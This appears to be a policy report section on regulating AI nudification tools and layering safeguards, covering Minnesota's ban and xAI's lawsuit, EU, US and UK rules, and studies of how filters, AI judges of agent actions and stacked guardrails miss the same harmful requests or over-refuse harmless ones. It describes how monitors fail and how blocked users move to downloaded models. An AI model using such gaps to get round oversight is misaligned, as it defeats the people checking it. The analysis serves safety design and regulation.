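Minnesota's legislators passed their ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A federal judge twice refused to block it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue.

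On 2 October, an appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The law had been in effect for two months. The order doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. xAI says Grok Imagine has rigorous protections against such images. The company has begun suing users it accuses of getting round them.

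Fortune (2026) reports that xAI also objects to the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's law, because it covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. This is a reasonable objection to the law's scope, but a weaker argument against banning realistic fake nudes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that wholly synthetic images of child abuse are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Minnesota's law covers only pictures of identifiable people, which makes it easier to defend. Fortune notes that courts had blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's had survived so far.

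European companies can also object that the ban restricts free expression. The EU tried to answer this objection in its regulation, where it acknowledges that the ban interferes with expression and business but justifies the interference by exempting consensual images, cartoons and edits that don't increase nudity.

### Providers and apps

The EU's AI Act distinguishes companies that make general-purpose models from those that provide finished AI systems (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Both groups have duties even if they are based outside the EU. Model makers must document their models, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, have fewer duties. They break the nudification ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material, so they are not in breach when a badly protected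 system produces it by accident.

EU transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes must carry a label. A label may stop a voter from believing a fake speech, but it does little for someone whose fake nude is circulating at school.

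American states have put their companion-chatbot duties on the operator of the service, who may not have made the model. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that the companion isn't human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users and lets people sue over violations that injure them. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, but an operator can avoid these extra duties if it doesn't know its users' ages.

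### Platforms

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, but not to create or possess them. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces these requirements.

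The 48-hour rule doesn't require a platform to inspect everything its users post, but victims have to find a picture before they can report it. The rule may also encourage overblocking, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. They therefore risk more by leaving a reported picture up than by deleting it.

Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit and a duty to block re-uploads of the same image, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The government also plans to extend the rules on illegal content to AI chatbots, which could close the gap that stopped Ofcom from investigating xAI.

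American states have less freedom to regulate platforms because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, limits online companies' liability for what other people post. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that states can regulate people who make and share deepfakes, but only Congress can regulate the platforms. He was discussing election deepfakes on social networks. Image generators are a harder case because the user supplies the photograph and the request, but the company's model makes the picture. Minnesota's ban doesn't resolve whether Section 230 covers them, because it leaves that law unchanged (Davis and Pampuch, *Act Summary*, 2026).

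### App stores and operating systems

Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that make app stores responsible for checking ages. The store must verify each account holder's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything, and share the age group with the app's developer. Utah set its main duties to begin in May 2026, and Texas set a start date of 1 January 2026.

In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The ruling was preliminary and didn't bind the courts in Utah. But the comparison shows the weakness of age checks at the app store, which affect everyone who wants a weather app as well as children looking for a chatbot.

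California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 and due to start on 1 January 2027, puts the duty on operating system providers. The person setting up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system then sends apps the user's age group, which is one of four. Nobody has to show an identity document, which makes the law less intrusive than those in Utah and Texas but easier to evade by entering a false age.

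Under the California law, once an app receives a signal that a user is under 18, its developer legally knows this. If the app is a companion chatbot, the extra duties in SB 243 could then apply. However, the signal wouldn't correct inaccurate age ratings, the main weakness that the October audit found in Apple's and Google's stores.

### A hobbyist, a developer and a student

Suppose a hobbyist retrains an open-weight image model to make nudes and publishes the new weights. A developer puts them in a photo-editing app, and a student uses it to undress a picture of an adult classmate without her consent.

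| Person or company | England and Wales | Minnesota's ban, if courts restore it | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Liable if a reasonable person would think the weights were for fake nudes | Unclear, because using the weights may take technical skill | Probably not liable for publishing weights alone |
| App developer | Liable, unless the developer took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse | Liable for each use | Liable |
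| App store | Probably protected if it removes the app promptly once it knows | Possibly liable if it advertises the app | Probably not covered |
| Carrier | Exempt for carrying the traffic | Not covered | Not covered |
| Student | Liable for making the picture | Not covered | Not covered for private use |

The app's developer is the easiest party to hold liable. If the feature is a selling point, the developer would have difficulty arguing that the app has some other purpose or that they tried to prevent abuse.

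The hobbyist might escape the EU's ban because it applies to AI systems, and weights without an interface are normally just a model. Someone who publishes weights for fun may also not be placing anything on the market. The rules for general-purpose models probably wouldn't apply, because the Commission's guidance normally treats someone who alters a model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

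In England, the student has committed an offence by intentionally making the picture without the classmate's consent or a reasonable belief that the classmate had consented. Parliament created this offence in the part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 titled *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February. The US federal law would apply only if the student shared the picture. Some American states punish creation, but Ding and colleagues found that several of them don't clearly define "creator", which could mean the student, the developer or even the hobbyist.

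Now suppose the student lives in Minnesota, runs the weights on a home computer and keeps the picture private. There is no app developer, and no platform to receive a removal request. Minnesota's ban is on hold and might exempt the student anyway, and the Take It Down Act doesn't cover making the picture. None of the laws in this example would make anyone liable. But if the classmate were under 18, the student could be prosecuted for making child sexual abuse material.

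The company that trained the original model would probably not be liable for the picture in any version of the example, because it made a general tool that somebody else altered. Carriers are also largely exempt, whereas Pennsylvania's struck-down law threatened them with prosecution. The British Act exempts carriers as long as they only transmit what users send, and gives hosting companies a similar exemption until they learn what they are storing. Hosting sites therefore have a reason to act on reports, but the exemption doesn't require them to inspect models before publishing them.

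## How do controls at several layers work together?

The model's developer, the app, the app store and the phone could each have stopped the student in the last example from turning the classmate's picture into a fake nude. None of them would catch every attempt, but each might catch some that the others miss. Engineers call layering safeguards in this way defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together only once in 10 billion times, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

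### What two filters miss and what they wrongly block

Suppose two filters check every request and either can block it. They miss shares m1 and m2 of the harmful requests, and wrongly block shares f1 and f2 of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent:

share of harmful requests that both miss = m1 × m2

share of harmless requests that at least one blocks = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss 1% and wrongly block 1.99%. Whether the second filter is worth adding depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the second filter catches nine more of them and blocks about 9,900 more harmless ones.

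A company can avoid this by having the first filter send the requests it flags to the second instead of blocking them. If a request is blocked only when both filters flag it, wrongful blocks fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to 19%, because a harmful request gets through if either filter misses it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the first filter in their two-stage system oversensitive.

All of this assumes that the layers are independent, which few people who recommend them have checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

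### Why filters fail together

Some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two filters always catch the 80 of every 100 that are easy, and each independently misses half of the 20 that are hard. Each filter then misses 10 of the 100. On average, five get past both, although multiplying the two 10% miss rates would predict one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the corrected formula:

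share that both miss = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

Here r is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and about 0.44 in the example.

Real filters can miss many of the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents, programs in which a model acts for its user through tools such as email or a database. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

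A judge missed far fewer harmful actions when paired with a simple filter that looks for forbidden patterns in the text of an action. The filter alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted if their misses were independent. But the pair missed only seven actions, too few to prove independence. The filter missed 53% of the harmful actions in another set, drawn mostly from cloud computing, which its rules didn't cover. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the filter's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had jointly missed. So a company that tests each filter alone can pay for an improvement that doesn't help the combined system catch more harmful actions.

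Similar training may be another reason for shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. In a more recent test by Nogueira and colleagues, five AI models wrote programs and settled disagreements by majority vote. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

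### Testing the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small, weakly protected language model and attacked them separately and together. One safeguard, a classifier, provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3% of the attacks by itself, and all seven together let through 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The same classifier let through 19% of a second kind of attack.

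Without the classifier, the best single safeguard let through 65%, and the remaining six together let through 57%. The expected figure for the six, based on the separate tests, was 47%, so stacking them gave less than half of the expected benefit.

Wrongful refusals were also more common than expected. Based on the separate tests, the full stack should have refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards changed the text or instructions that others received. Ordinary requests would produce fewer refusals, but the test shows that testing safeguards separately doesn't reliably predict how many harmless requests the full stack will refuse.

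These experiments combined filters around one model or agent. Controls run by different companies may have more varied weaknesses, since an app store reviews apps while a phone can check finished pictures. But they can also fail together, as when someone runs a downloaded model at home and avoids the API host, the app store and the carrier's block.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

Suppose 1,000 harmful attempts would all succeed without controls, 700 of them using hosted models and 300 using downloaded ones. A filter at the API stops 95% of the 700, or 665, and leaves 335 successes. If a fifth of the 665 blocked attempts are then repeated successfully with a downloaded model, that adds 133, for a total of 468.

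harmful outputs = 300 + 700 × (1 − c) + 700 × c × s

Here c is the share that the filter catches and s is the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere. With s at a fifth, even a perfect API filter would leave 440 successes, only 28 fewer. A much weaker control that stopped 30% of attempts on downloaded models would prevent about 130, as long as those users didn't find another route. Adding a mediocre control where there is none would be better than adding a second filter at the API.

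The result depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that even removable safeguards can deter opportunists. Both points suggest that s is low. But a blocked user may not need skill if somebody else has already altered the model and put it on a website.

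The closest measurement comes from pornography. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult sites to verify ages, and Pornhub and other prominent sites responded by closing to everyone in those states. Brown, Davis and Pope, in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites:

- 50 were on sites that ignored the law and never closed.
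- 30 continued on the closed sites through VPNs.
- 10 moved from the closed sites to the open ones.
- 10 disappeared.

Coverage was therefore 50%, and four-fifths of the covered viewing continued. If s were also four-fifths in the AI example, the API filter would leave 867 successes out of 1,000. Switching to another video site is much easier than installing a model, so four-fifths is probably too high for people who would have to install one. It may be about right for those who only need to find another nudify site.

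Looking only at the sites that complied with age verification laws would make the laws seem far more effective than they were. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, by Ross, Vinals Musquera and Sanderson, found that searches for the main complying site fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a site that didn't comply rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

Blocking many sites at once seems to work better than blocking one. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019) report in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that when British carriers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites and VPNs. When carriers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site.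 Those users also had a legal way to get what they wanted, while someone seeking a fake nude of a colleague does not.

Evidence on sexual deepfakes is more discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and MrDeepFakes closed within a week of each other in spring 2025. They predicted each forum's deepfake activity from its other pornographic sections and compared this with the actual activity. One forum gained 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted. The request board on 4chan gained about 3,300 posts, and most of its threads asked for fake sexual images.

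Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity without suppressing it. Some of it probably moved, but image generators also improved during 2025, which could have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event.

### Which controls suit which harms?

Halving the number of successful attempts is an achievement for some harms, but for others a single success could be a disaster. Harms also differ in how much someone has to know about a request to judge it.

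| Harm | Could one success be a disaster? | What a judgement depends on | Where controls fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of real people | For the victim, yes, but every image prevented helps | Consent, which is hard to verify | Hosts, apps, app stores and model-hosting sites |
| Harmful chatbot conversations with children | Occasionally, in a crisis | Age, earlier conversations and state of mind | The app, with help from the device |
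| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Often the user's profession | The API, and the training data of open-weight models |
| Disputed political speech | Rarely | Context on which people disagree | The user's choice of app and model |
| Harmful actions by AI agents | Sometimes | What the owner has permitted | The app that runs the agent, and the device |

Layering many imperfect controls works well for sexual images, because each control deters some users and a mistaken refusal to undress someone in a photograph does little harm to an honest user.

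Layers can help protect children by sharing information. For example, a phone can send a chatbot app the age of a 12-year-old user, which helps the app choose a suitable answer without the phone needing access to the conversation. Adding more filters wouldn't do much, because most layers lack the information to judge a conversation.

With biological weapons, a low miss rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring the effort an attacker would need instead. Testers try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests while the developer records their hours. Each time the developer would have banned a tester, it adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. The developer then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that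 much time.

Under this method, the layers' delays add up. In an invented example, if evading the filters took 40 hours and led to three bans, each adding 20 hours, an attacker would need 100 hours. The method can show whether refusals, identity checks, classifiers and bans are enough together when none is enough alone. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 who use a hosted model, so it doesn't show what happens if they switch to a downloaded one.

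For political speech, extra layers mostly add mistakes. If five companies in a chain each wrongly refused 2% of lawful political requests, and their errors were independent, almost 10% of those requests would fail. The extra layers usually don't prevent a catastrophe that would justify this loss, and each one gives governments another place to apply pressure.

An AI agent can delete a company's database with a single command, so checks have to act before the command runs. The company running the agent knows the agent's task and can limit its access to systems and data. It can also send doubtful actions to a person for review. In Yang's test, one AI judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals to a human counted as catches, and 9.8% when they didn't. The higher rate applies to a company that uses this judge but has nobody to review the referrals.

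### Who is responsible when several companies share the duty?

If five companies could each have stopped an abusive image, each can say that it relied on the other four. The companion app Chai similarly relied on its outside partner.

The law often doesn't regulate the companies at any of these layers. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. Most of the rest target the individuals who make, request or share the images.

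The best reply is to give each company its own duty that an outsider can test, rather than a vague shared one. A host could be required to refuse requests to undress people in photographs, and an app store could be required to test the image apps it sells. Neither could then excuse its own failure by blaming the other. A company that combines several safeguards in a product should also be responsible for how they work together, since each can pass its own test while the combination performs badly.

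As Gomes observes, liability gives companies an incentive to behave but doesn't deal with misuse by people who aren't in business.

Legislators can also add layers for bad reasons. Lueks and colleagues warn that when people get around age checks, legislators will be tempted to restrict VPNs, which many employees need for work, and then open-source operating systems. Either restriction would affect far more people than the original rule. Legislators should have to show what a new layer adds, not just that the last one failed.

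### Measures outside the layers

Somebody planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment as well as instructions. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity. That check works equally well whether the instructions came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

Policing matters more for fake nudes because making them requires no special materials. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people requesting them on 4chan frequently described the women as their girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. A victim may be able to suggest a suspect even when the poster is anonymous, and an investigation can succeed without the model maker's help. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest studying whether more active enforcement would reduce displacement, since the new law alone didn't seem to deter the people they observed.

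Some victims will need help however good the controls are. They may need someone to get the pictures taken down, a school that acts against the student responsible, or counselling. Ding and colleagues cite nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected around the world. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their photographs from the yearbook. This gives abusers fewer pictures, but it means the likely victims are the ones who have to withdraw.
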